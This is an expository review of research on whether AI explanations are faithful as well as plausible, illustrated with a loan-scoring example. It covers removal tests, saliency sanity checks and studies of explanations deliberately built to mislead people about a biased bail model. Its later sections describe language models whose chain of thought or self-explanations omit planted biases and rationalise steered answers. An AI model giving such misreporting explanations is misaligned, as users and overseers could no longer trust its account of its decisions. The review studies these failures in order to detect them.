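Jacovi and Goldberg found some support for this worry in an experiment with real systems. They trained a separate program to guess a system's verdict from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On news articles, it was right 35% to 42% of the time for three systems, compared with 25% by chance. The positions therefore carried information about the verdict that no reader would think to look for, although the experiment does not prove that the systems used it.

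They conclude that an explanation must be faithful, and that what users take it to mean must also match what the system did. They propose a system that makes its prediction from the whole text, then finds words that produce the same prediction on their own. It can accurately present those words as supporting evidence, without claiming that nothing else mattered.

An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. In their first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve. But they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached its answers.

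### Testing an explanation by removal

Researchers can test faithfulness without asking anyone's opinion, by changing the input and observing how the model responds. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark built from seven collections of texts in which people had marked the words that supported the right answer. It scores agreement with those marks separately from faithfulness, which it measures in two ways.

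Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it sees the whole text x, and let r be the words that the explanation names. Then:

Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model becomes much less confident without the named words. For sufficiency, a low score is good because it means the named words alone produce nearly the same confidence as the whole text.

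The loan formula produces a score instead of a probability, and a lower score means a firmer refusal. We can therefore measure how far the score rises. Deleting a feature from an application would leave the formula with a gap, so we replace it with the average for all applicants. The short letter names missed payments and debts:

| Application | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As submitted | 36 | |
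| Missed payments and debts set to their means | 51 | +15 |
| Income and postcode set to their means | 45 | +9 |

Removing the two features named in the letter raises the score by 15, which is the letter's comprehensiveness. Removing the other two leaves only the named ones in place and raises the score by 9, which is its sufficiency. The letter names the more important pair of features but does not account for 9 of the 24 points that separate the applicant from the average.

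The last row also shows that the two reasons in the letter, though real, were not enough for a refusal, which a reader of the letter could not have known. A score of 45 is a pass, so someone with the same missed payment and debts but an average income and postcode score would have received the loan.

### Why removal tests disagree

The result of a removal test depends on what the researcher counts as a change. Suppose the lender counts only a change in the decision. Setting any one of the four features to its mean brings the score to at least 40 and reverses the refusal, so a letter that named only income would pass, as would any other letter that named fewer than four features. But these letters would all fail a test that keeps the named features and sets the rest to their means, because the lender would still refuse only if the letter named all four.

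The replacement value matters as well. The lender could use the average of applicants who only just passed, as US rules on credit notices allow, or it could use zero:

| Replacement value | Missed payments and debts removed | Income and postcode removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all applicants | +15 | +9 |
| Mean of those who just passed | +9 | −4 |
| Zero | +24 | −40 |

Income and postcode together appear to have hurt the applicant with the first replacement but helped with the other two. Images raise the same difficulty, since a tester can replace a pixel with black, an average colour, random noise or a blur. Wang and Wang note that nobody has shown any of these to be free of information.

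A test may also measure something that the explanation was not designed to show. SHAP ranks the missed payment and the debts highest, and removing both raises the score by 15. LIME gives its largest weights to the missed payment and the postcode, and removing those raises it by only 14. This smaller increase does not make LIME less accurate, because the test measures distance from the average applicant, which LIME does not measure.

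Removal tests work best when each feature makes a separate contribution, as in the loan formula. Suppose another lender refuses anyone with a missed payment or debts above €15,000. Our applicant has both, so removing just one doesn't change the refusal, and a tester who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

Finally, removal can produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training. Wang and Wang blacked out pixels in photographs, either at random or in the order given by each of several saliency methods, and measured how quickly an image classifier's score for the right answer fell. At first, random removal lowered the score faster than some of the methods, including Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image. Scattered black dots seem to disrupt the classifier more than one solid patch. Removing random pixels from within the region that Grad-CAM marked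 as important lowered the score faster than either approach alone, so both the location and the scattering had an effect.

One way to avoid this problem is to retrain the model on images with pixels missing, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar. But this means retraining the model again for each number of pixels removed, and the model tested is then different from the one in use.

In their first paper, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful, yes or no. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. The lender could report, for example, that its short letter covers 15 of this applicant's 24 lost points, and say which average it used.

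### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

A cruder test can show that an explanation hardly depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the saliency maps. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

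They also tested the maps by shuffling the labels of the training images and training a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. A network can do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than chance. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

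| Method | What happened to its maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient (how much a small change in each pixel would alter the output) | Changed, as they should |
| Grad-CAM | Changed, as they should |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) | Stayed almost the same with random weights |
| Guided Grad-CAM (a combination of the previous two) | Stayed almost the same with random weights |
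| Integrated gradients, and gradient multiplied by input | Looked similar, but the positive and negative values no longer matched |

The last row shows why looking at a map is a poor test. In one series of maps, a bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. But the correlation between the old and new values had dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply by the image itself, so the bird shows through whatever the network does.

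Adebayo and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Some of the maps looked very similar to that output. Viewers expect a crisp outline of a bird from a bird classifier, so a rater might well prefer one to a blurry map that reflects the network better.

Later work has qualified the test but not replaced it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. The researchers made images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified checks. Its earlier failure may therefore have come partly from the test images, because a good map and a useless one can look alike when a picture contains one obvious object.

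*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied both tests to programs that locate objects in a scene. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) warns that some methods score well on other measures but fail the randomisation tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the check on a newer design of image classifier and found that randomising the weights changed its maps considerably. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on a network's weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

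### Explanations built to mislead

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) set out to mislead people. They first asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider previous time in jail and failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They also wrote three sets of rules that imitated its output, and randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model's own rules or one of the imitations. Each student said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

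| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with all four facts | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of the four | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the two wanted facts | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

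Each group had only about ten students, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is very large. The researchers had also warned the students that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

The imitations could agree with the model so closely because facts about people are correlated. If everyone in a group A postcode earned more than €55,000 and nobody else did, an explanation could replace the lender's postcode rule with an income rule and still match every decision. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can agree with a model on every case and still mislead in this way. They call this agreement fidelity, which is weaker than faithfulness to what the model computes because it covers only the outputs.

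A tester who can run the model could expose the deception by changing only a defendant's race in the data. Asking questions may help too. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore how the model treated defendants of different races and genders, only one trusted it.

### Harm that nobody intended

Most misleading explanations probably aren't meant to mislead. Ehsan and Riedl use the term "explainability pitfalls" for the harm that such explanations do, whereas dark patterns are deliberate.

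The lender's short letter is a deception if a manager deleted the postcode to avoid complaints, and a pitfall if the lender dropped it because a shorter version did better in user tests. The applicant is equally uninformed in both cases, but the remedies differ. An auditor who suspects deception would look for a record of who removed the postcode and why. A pitfall leaves no such record, so the lender has to routinely compare its letters with the formula to catch it.

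Pitfalls also include harm from explanations that are entirely accurate. For example, people who could read the apartment-price formula were worse at noticing an inflated price. A removal test would not have found that problem, so a lender needs to test its letters on people as well as on the model.

Even experts are too ready to believe that explanations are faithful, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, who cite research by Kaur and colleagues on data scientists' use of interpretability tools. An organisation would normally ask data scientists to check an explanation before anyone else sees it.

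According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the worst case may be a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending and believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it. The judge would then have to defend a legal decision with reasons that played no part in the prediction.

### How researchers check explanations in cancer imaging

Medicine is a field where such mistakes could do serious harm, and its researchers mostly rely on expert opinion. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies, published between 2017 and 2024, of AI systems that analyse scans for cancer. In 82% of them, the researchers used only post hoc explanations, most often heat maps. Just over half of the studies, 193, reported any check of the explanations:

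| Type of check | Studies | Share of the 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement by experts or users | 104 | 53.9% |
| A mixture of methods | 74 | 38.3% |
| Quantitative metrics | 10 | 5.2% |
| Comparison with clinical knowledge | 8 | 4.1% |

Some studies appear in more than one row. The figure of 10 understates the use of metrics, because many of the mixed checks combined metrics with expert opinion. But Fotopoulos and colleagues found that most of the metrics measured how good the model's predictions were, which doesn't show whether the explanations were faithful.

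In the expert checks, doctors typically judged whether an explanation agreed with their own reasoning. That can be valuable, because only doctors can say whether a map is useful to them, and if a faithful map highlights a label in the corner of a scan, a radiologist will see that the model has learned the wrong thing. But if the model relies on the label and an unfaithful map highlights the tumour, the radiologist would approve the map and miss the model's fault.

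Checking explanations more often does not necessarily solve this problem. Researchers checked explanations in 76.9% of mammography studies but only 43.1% of MRI studies, and most of the difference came from expert judgement (61.5% against 25.5%). A team with its own model could easily add a randomisation test. Outsiders can rarely run one, because only 65 of the 371 studies shared any code.

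## How much is lost when explanations are fitted to people?

Developers fit explanations to people in several ways, and some lose more than others. A lender that shortens its letter explaining a decision leaves out true reasons. If it trains its model to show the reasons people expect, the explanation may change while the decisions stay much the same. If it describes the model only in familiar concepts, it cannot describe anything else the model uses. Researchers have measured these losses on different scales, so no single figure covers them.

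### Shortening the explanation

The lender's short letter about the missed payment and the debts covers 15 of the applicant's 24 lost points, so it leaves out a little over a third of the explanation. It also doesn't mention that a group A postcode alone would have brought the score to 46, enough for approval.

The lender can measure this second kind of loss by looking at all applicants with the same missed payment and debts. These applicants need an income of €42,500 to pass if they live in a group A postcode, and €55,000 if they live elsewhere. Suppose that half of them live in group A, and that in both areas 80% earn at least €42,500 and 50% earn at least €55,000. The lender then approves 65% of them, so most of the people who fit the letter's reasons for refusal get the loan.

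With the postcode added, the letter covers 20 of the 24 points, but the lender still approves half of the applicants who match on all three factors. The short letter would be nearly complete for an applicant with three missed payments and otherwise identical details, who would score 12 and would need to earn at least €72,500 even in a group A postcode. How much is lost by shortening the letter therefore depends on the applicant, so the lender cannot measure it once for the whole letter format.

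Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) make this distinction precise for explanations that give weights to a few features. Let f be the model's output, from −1 (refuse) to +1 (approve), let x be the case explained, and let z be a similar case drawn at random. The explanation w gives each case a score, w·z, by adding up its weights. Two errors are then possible:

Fidelity error = average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over all the similar cases

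Relevance error = average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over the similar cases where w·z = w·x

The fidelity error measures how well the explanation imitates the model across the whole neighbourhood. The relevance error covers only the cases that the explanation does not distinguish from the one it explains. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the share of those cases in which the model decides the other way, like the 65% above. In one invented example, an explanation of a loan approval would have to list six conditions to guarantee the result, but listing only the two on income and debt leaves a relevance error of just 2%.

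Koriche and colleagues trained neural networks on 16 datasets and explained ten cases from each with LIME and with two methods of their own. Each explanation had five non-zero weights. Their own methods also required anchoring, which means that the explanation must reproduce the model's output exactly for the case it explains (w·x = f(x)). LIME does not require this, and it missed the exact output in all 160 cases. In seven of the 80 yes-or-no cases it was off by more than 1, which normally means that its explanation pointed to the opposite decision.

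The table compares LIME with the more exact of the two new methods on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, anchored | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.095 | 0.106 | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Income (Adult) | 0.144 | 0.152 | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Speed dating | 0.182 | 0.208 | 25.7% | 19.6% |

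On three of these datasets, LIME was more faithful on average but less reliable for the person reading the explanation. Its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. LIME can lower its average error by fitting the neighbouring cases better and the case being explained worse, and its advantage in fidelity was greater when its error on that case was larger. More samples did not help LIME, and on the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

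Length was therefore only part of the problem, since the anchored explanations were just as short. On four datasets, the relevance error of the anchored explanations fell steadily as the limit rose from one feature to eight. These results call for some caution because Koriche and colleagues designed their methods with relevance in mind, whereas LIME's developers did not, and because the errors varied widely among the ten cases from each dataset. The researchers also created similar cases by flipping features independently, which can produce combinations that no real person has.

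They justify short explanations with older psychological research, which found that people could hold about seven items in short-term memory but reason about only four or five interacting ones. They did not test any explanations on readers. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) did so in *COGAM*, which measures a chart's difficulty by the number of visual chunks a reader takes in. They checked this count against people's reading times, then built explanations that mixed detailed curves with simpler straight lines. Compared with the alternatives they tested, this mixture could reduce mental effort without reducing accuracy, or increase accuracy without adding effort. A developer who chooses carefully what to simplify can therefore avoid some of the loss that comes with shortening an explanation.

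### Training explanations to match human reasons

Some developers change the model so that its explanations look right. In explanation-guided learning, people mark the evidence a model should use, such as the outline of an object in a photograph, and training rewards the model for using it. Developers hope that a model whose explanations point to the right evidence will also base its answers on it.

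Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this hope on pictures in which they controlled both the right evidence and the wrong. They pasted items of clothing onto photographs of unrelated subjects and trained networks to recognise which of ten kinds of clothing each picture showed. Each training set had 20,000 pictures. The researchers then added shortcuts, or clues that predicted the answer without having anything to do with the clothing:

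- a coloured square in the top left corner
- a background subject that tended to go with one kind of clothing
- a colour tint over the whole picture

The shortcut matched the right answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, compared with 10% by chance. A network could do well by learning that a square of a certain colour meant a coat. In a second set of test pictures, the shortcuts were random, so a network that relied on them would do badly.

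Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. The researchers added a term to it:

Loss = classification error + λ × guidance term

The number λ sets the strength of the guidance. They tried five strengths and four guidance terms, two of which acted on the explanation and two on the training pictures:

| Guidance term | What the network loses points for | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
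| Invariance | The share of the saliency map that lies outside the garment | The explanation |
| Alignment | A poor match between the saliency map and the garment's outline (1 minus their cosine similarity) | The explanation |
| Sufficiency | Wrong answers on a copy of the picture that shows only the garment | The training pictures |
| Uncertainty | Confident answers on a copy with the garment covered | The training pictures |

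A lender training a neural network to score applications could make a similar choice about its postcode problem. It could penalise the network whenever an attribution fell on the postcode, or also train it on copies of the applications with the postcode blanked out.

The researchers used four measures. Robustness was accuracy on pictures with random shortcuts. Reliance was the network's accuracy on the garment alone minus its accuracy on the shortcut alone. Plausibility was the share of an explanation's total attribution that fell inside the garment. They measured fidelity with a removal test, comparing how soon the network changed its answer when they removed pixels in the explanation's order of importance and in the reverse order.

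| Measure | Guidance on the explanation | Guidance through the training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Average gain of at most 1.6 percentage points | Average gain of up to 4.8 points |
| Reliance on the garment | Small and inconsistent changes | Clear gains from sufficiency when the shortcut was separate from the garment |
| Plausibility | Average gain of up to 14 points | Modest gains from sufficiency, no consistent gain from uncertainty |
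| Fidelity | Gains in some settings, mainly for gradient-based maps | Often lower with sufficiency |

Guiding the explanation thus mostly improved how it looked. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim for it directly. Training on pictures of the garment alone changed the network more, because those pictures lacked the shortcut.

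In one case, the researchers trained a network with all four terms on pictures whose coloured square matched the answer 95% of the time. The network became more accurate on random shortcuts and relied more on the garment, and its explanations pointed to the garment much more. Judged by those three measures alone, the training succeeded, but fidelity fell across the explanation methods. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the explanations had shifted further towards the garment than the network itself had. The network still responded to the square, and its new explanations under-reported this.

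The gains in plausibility appeared mostly in gradient-based saliency maps, the kind of explanation used in training. LIME and SHAP explanations of the same networks improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. This suggests that an auditor could easily check a guided model by explaining it with a method its developers did not train on and seeing whether the shortcut reappears.

The experiment is limited by its artificial pictures and by shortcuts that are cleaner than most real ones. The researchers also chose each guidance strength by its accuracy on the random-shortcut test and then reported the gain on that same test, which probably overstates every method's gain a little. Most of the published detail concerns one network design, although a second design led to the same general conclusions. The results also don't rule out guidance on explanations, which Dembinsky and colleagues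 accept can help when the target reflects real causes. They cite a study of cracks in materials whose target was the physical stress around a crack's tip instead of an outline drawn by a person.

### Describing a model in human concepts

Developers can also translate a model's workings into concepts that people already have. Suppose the lender describes every decision in terms of "ability to repay", which covers income and debts, and "payment record". For the refused applicant, the first concept accounts for 10 lost points and the second for 9. The remaining 5 came from the postcode, which neither concept covers. A designer who wanted the total to add up might include them in "ability to repay", making it 15. The applicant would then overestimate how much their income and debts had counted.

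A stricter approach is to build the concepts into the model. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network estimates a list of human concepts, and a second part makes the decision from those estimates alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) measured the loss of accuracy using photographs of 200 species of birds and 112 attributes such as wing colour. An ordinary network identified about 83% of the birds correctly. A concept bottleneck model whose two parts were trained separately identified about 76%.

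Despite that loss, the attributes may still have been enough to tell the species apart. When the first part got a wing wrong, the second part had no other information from the photograph to correct the mistake. The loss also depends on the task. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, the concept models did no worse than the ordinary model.

When Koh and colleagues trained the two parts of the bird model together, accuracy rose to about 80%. Joint training can recover accuracy through leakage, which makes the explanation less reliable. Suppose the lender's network learned to estimate an applicant's ability to repay as 0.70 outside group A and 0.71 inside it. The figures would look the same to a loan officer, but the second part of the network could use the last digit to add the ten points for the postcode. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research on leakage as further evidence that controlling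 the visible explanation does not control what the model uses.

Their own experiment also shows the limits of a human vocabulary. The outline of a garment divides a picture into the garment and everything else. Removing everything outside the outline removes a coloured square, but it doesn't fully remove a tint over the whole picture, because the tint colours the garment too. Guidance with the outline was weaker and less reliable against tints than against squares. The lender would have the same difficulty with information spread across many features. It can blank out an applicant's postcode, but if income also differs between neighbourhoods, the income figure still carries information about where the applicant lives.

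### Evidence that both qualities can go together

Some researchers doubt that developers have to choose between faithfulness and plausibility. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) compared six explanation methods on three tasks: judging film reviews, recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant, and labelling news posts by topic. The models were BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s. LIME and the Shapley value (the method underlying SHAP) were generally the most faithful in removal tests, and also agreed well with human-style judgements about which words mattered most. Lu and Ma conclude that developers could aim for both at once.

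GPT-4 produced the human-style judgements by ranking the words in each text by importance. To justify using it, Lu and Ma compared some of its rankings with those of one researcher and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.86. But GPT-4's full rankings correlated only weakly with those of the explanation methods.

The better result, an overlap of more than 60%, was for the four most important words in the film reviews and voice commands. Because these texts averaged only seven to nine words, two random choices of four words would overlap by about half, so agreement was not far above chance.

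GPT-4's own rankings are more informative because it had no access to the inside of BERT or RoBERTa, yet on the news posts it did better on the removal tests than several methods that had access. On BERT, removing the words GPT-4 chose lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.58, compared with 0.89 for the Shapley value and 0.22 for integrated gradients. A person's guess can evidently be quite faithful when a model relies on sensible words, as these models apparently did. Lu and Ma did not plant any shortcuts, and they compared existing explanations without adapting them to suit readers. Their study shows that faithful explanations can also be plausible, but it does not measure what happens when a developer pursues plausibility.

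In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) went further and made explanations part of the system, which recommends places on Google Maps. For each user and place, a language model writes one reason the user might like the place and one reason they might not. A separate recommender predicts the user's rating from both texts and the user's history. The language model learns by trial and error to write whatever makes those predictions more accurate.

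A recommendation system whose language model learned from the recommender reduced prediction error by a little over 3% compared with the best of 21 other systems. In a study, 566 people read an imaginary history of ten visited places and chose the most informative of five explanations for visiting another. They chose the new system's explanation 61.5% of the time and the runner-up's 16.6%. They chose the explanation from a version whose language model had not learned from the recommender only 9.1% of the time, so people preferred explanations from the model that had learned to make them useful to a machine.

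Wang and colleagues report that the explanations did as well as others, or better, on tests of faithfulness, and conclude that making them useful did not make them less faithful. They consider two kinds of faithfulness, namely whether a text reflects how the recommender reached its prediction and whether it gives the user's real reasons. Only the first matters to someone who wants to understand the model, because a text could accurately describe a customer's love of quiet cafés and still misdescribe the prediction.

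The recommender uses these explanations to make its predictions, which gives them one advantage over ordinary post hoc explanations. But the two texts together received about 39% of the recommender's attention, a measure of how heavily it weighted each input, and the rest went to information that the texts need not mention. The recommender also turns each text into numbers, which may affect the prediction for reasons other than the one a reader would take from the words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee of faithfulness.

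The study is also weaker evidence on fitting explanations to people than it first appears, because the training target was accuracy and human preference was a by-product. It comes closest to testing human preference as the target in an additional experiment, where the researchers instead rewarded explanations for scoring well on common measures of explanation quality, and the recommendations became less accurate.

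### The case for an explanation people can understand

Defenders of human-centred design can fairly reply to all these figures that a faithful explanation is no use if nobody understands it. The loss that matters is in what readers learn, and they may learn almost nothing from a complete explanation. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh could not interpret attributions that seemed accurate, and the EU's highest court has ruled that a complex formula does not satisfy an applicant's right to an explanation.

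Suppose the lender used a formula with 300 terms and tested its letters by asking readers which factors had counted. Readers of the full list might recall one factor on average, while readers of a two-factor letter recalled both. The shorter letter would then have taught them more about the model. On this argument, a lender that insisted on listing every factor would be writing for its own records rather than for the applicant.

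The argument holds for cutting and rewording, but not for replacing what the model used with something people would rather hear, since that teaches them something false. The argument also assumes that the omissions are harmless. Readers of the two-factor letter will probably assume it lists every factor, so an applicant could read hundreds of these letters without discovering that the lender used postcodes.

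The lender can prevent part of this misunderstanding by adding a sentence saying that other factors also counted. The sentence takes almost no effort to read, so the usual argument for brevity does not justify leaving it out.

### Remedies

When people object to a reason, changing the model may be the most effective response. If the lender replaced the postcode term with the average five points for every applicant, the refused applicant would score 41 and get the loan. Removing the postcode from the letter would change only what the applicant knew. In the clothing experiment, too, changing the evidence available in training worked better than correcting the explanation.

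But changing the model can be expensive. Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment in which a firm that could use only interpretable policies made 7.5% less profit. Income or another feature may also partly replace the postcode, so the lender would have to test the new model for differences between neighbourhoods.

Layered detail, with a short first screen and the rest on request, works only if the first screen lists every factor that counted against the applicant. With 300 terms, there might be dozens of these factors, and the lender would have to group them under headings. It should not put postcode under a heading such as "personal circumstances", where no applicant would expect to find it. The lender can also count how many people open the second screen. If almost nobody does, it should judge the explanation by the first screen alone.

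A lender could also **state the fidelity** of a short explanation. There are at least two ways to do this for the two-factor letter:

> These two reasons account for 15 of the 24 points by which you fell below our average applicant.

> We approved 65% of applicants with the same missed payment and the same debts as you.

Both sentences would be true, but the first makes the letter sound mostly complete, while the second should prompt the applicant to ask, rightly, what else went wrong. A lender that wanted to avoid that question would choose the first. An average over all applicants would be even worse, since LIME's average errors looked good in cases where its explanations were least reliable.

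Calculating such a figure for each applicant can be quick. The faster of the two methods that Koriche and colleagues developed took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation on a computer with a graphics processor, even with more than 1,600 features. But the figure depends on which applicants count as similar, so the lender would have to decide that in advance. Percentages can also confuse readers, and none of these experiments tested whether a statement of fidelity makes people more careful. Such a statement may be more useful to auditors and loan officers than to applicants.

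The best-supported remedy is to test both qualities separately. In the clothing experiment, choosing the guidance strength that did best on one measure did not reliably improve the others. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend that researchers say which quality they are claiming to improve. With a single combined score, a very appealing explanation could score well despite being wrong about the model. The lender could instead set a minimum for faithfulness, discard every letter below it, and choose the remaining letter that readers understand best.

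An evaluation of explanations would still need to test the model itself. Some of the most faithful explanations in the clothing experiment came from networks without guidance, because those explanations correctly pointed to the coloured square. These networks were bad classifiers, but a developer who saw only the fidelity scores of their explanations would have had no reason to retrain them.

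## Are a language model's explanations of itself both readable and true?

People can ask a large language model why it gave an answer, and researchers call its reply a self-explanation. The reply comes in plain words, and the person can request a shorter version, an example or a translation. A screen reader can read it aloud, and it allows the kind of dialogue that blind users overwhelmingly preferred in Sakib and colleagues' interviews. Even a false self-explanation can easily have at least five of the ten characteristics that Hughes and colleagues drew from published guidelines, because it can be adaptable, simple, interactive, conversational and understandable.

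Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that approves or refuses each application. A refused applicant asks why, and the model's answer cites the missed payment and the debts. The applicant then asks whether the postcode mattered, and the answer is no. Anyone at the lender could have checked that answer against the formula, but now the only explanation of the decision comes from the model itself.

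### Why training favours plausible explanations

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes the readability of self-explanations to two stages of training. A language model first learns from human-written text, so its explanations resemble the ones people write. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's responses and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Like the raters in user studies, these judges see only the text. Agarwal and colleagues consider RLHF equivalent to optimising for plausibility, and suggest that it may reduce faithfulness. They base this on how training works and give examples from GPT-3.5, but do not measure any loss of faithfulness.

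Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, found human-like features in the explanations of a later model, GPT-4. Of its responses to 200 instructions, 137 contained an explanation according to at least two of three raters. Of these, 79 listed contributing factors, which the researchers treat as a sign of human-like selection, and 86 used illustrations such as examples. Illustrations help readers without describing how the model reached its answer. For instance, a model that explains 12 ÷ 4 with slices of pizza probably did not calculate the answer that way. The raters judged none of the 137 explanations misleading, but they used "misleading" to mean arguing for a wrong answer, not misdescribing the model.

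Agarwal and colleagues accept that some users need plausibility more than faithfulness. A student who asks for the value of 5! learns more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than from being told that the model had memorised the answer. In one of the paper's invented cases, though, a model predicts epilepsy from the number of days since the patient's last appointment but explains the prediction by blood cell counts and serotonin. The doctor finds the explanation medically sensible and accepts a bad prediction. A developer could label the student's explanation as an arithmetic lesson without claiming that it describes the model.

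### Three texts that look alike

The sentence "Your missed payment counted against you" could appear in any of three kinds of text, and an applicant could not tell from the wording which kind they were reading.

| Text | How it comes about | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the answer | The model answers, and the user asks why | The model writes a good reason for an answer it reached in another way |
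| Chain of thought | The model writes out reasoning steps, then answers | The answer does not depend on the steps, or depends on something they omit |
| Narrated attributions | A method such as SHAP produces numbers, and a language model puts them into words | The text misstates the numbers, or repeats numbers that misdescribe the model |

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, and explanatory faithfulness, where the text describes how the model decided. Only reasoning written before the answer can be causally faithful. An explanation written afterwards may still be accurate, just as a loan officer can give the real reasons for a decision the next day.

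In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a language model's chain of thought was faithful, meaning that it described how the model reached its answer. They checked whether the answer changed when the model had no chain of thought. If it stayed the same, they saw no strong reason to believe the reasoning was faithful. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions the finding because it came from a single family of models. A capable model may also get an easy question right with or without written steps, and the steps could still describe its method.

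### Putting another method's numbers into words

The lender could keep its formula, calculate the SHAP attributions, and have a language model turn them into a letter. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) sorts the possible mistakes into three types, which for the refused applicant might be:

- **Rank:** the letter says that the debts counted most, when the missed payment did.
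- **Sign:** the letter says that the income helped, although its attribution was −4.
- **Value:** the letter mentions two missed payments instead of one.

In the paper's system, a checking component extracts the rank, sign and value of each feature from a draft and compares them with the SHAP output. It then identifies the features for the writing component to correct.

*Explingo* (2024) used GPT-4o both to write such texts and to grade them, at a cost of about 0.38 US cents each. GPT-4o sometimes gave wrong scores when a text contained comparative words such as "larger". The lender's letters would contain many comparisons because each attribution is relative to the average applicant.

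A check of rank, sign and value also cannot detect reasons that the writer invents. "You lost 6 points for your debts because they would make repayments hard to afford" has the right number, but the formula contains no judgement about affordability. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes these narratives as meant to give a plausible account of why and how features contribute. That aim encourages invented reasons, because SHAP calculates only how much features contribute.

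Readers like the stories that language models write to explain SHAP values. In surveys for *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), a general audience found the stories more convincing in 93.2% of cases. Respondents in another survey preferred them to SHAP plots for ease (79.0%), confidence (79.4%), speed (72.1%) and likelihood of use (85.3%). Experts outside data science agreed in 81.4% of cases that the stories were a valuable addition to the plots, but criticised them for covering too few features. These figures measure readers' opinions of the stories, so they would not reveal a story that gave a SHAP value the wrong sign.

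Narration has one clear advantage over self-explanation, which is that the lender can check the text against a table of SHAP values. If the two agree, the only remaining question is whether those values describe the model accurately.

### Influences that explanations leave out

Researchers can't look up the true reasons for a language model's decisions, so they plant an influence and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models example questions whose right answer was always the first option. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this steered the models towards wrong answers, and their explanations changed to support those answers. The explanations never mentioned the pattern, according to Kunz and Kuhlmann's summary.

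Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. The model chose option B when B meant "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options changed places, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Either explanation could seem reasonable on its own, but comparing them shows that the order of the options mattered.

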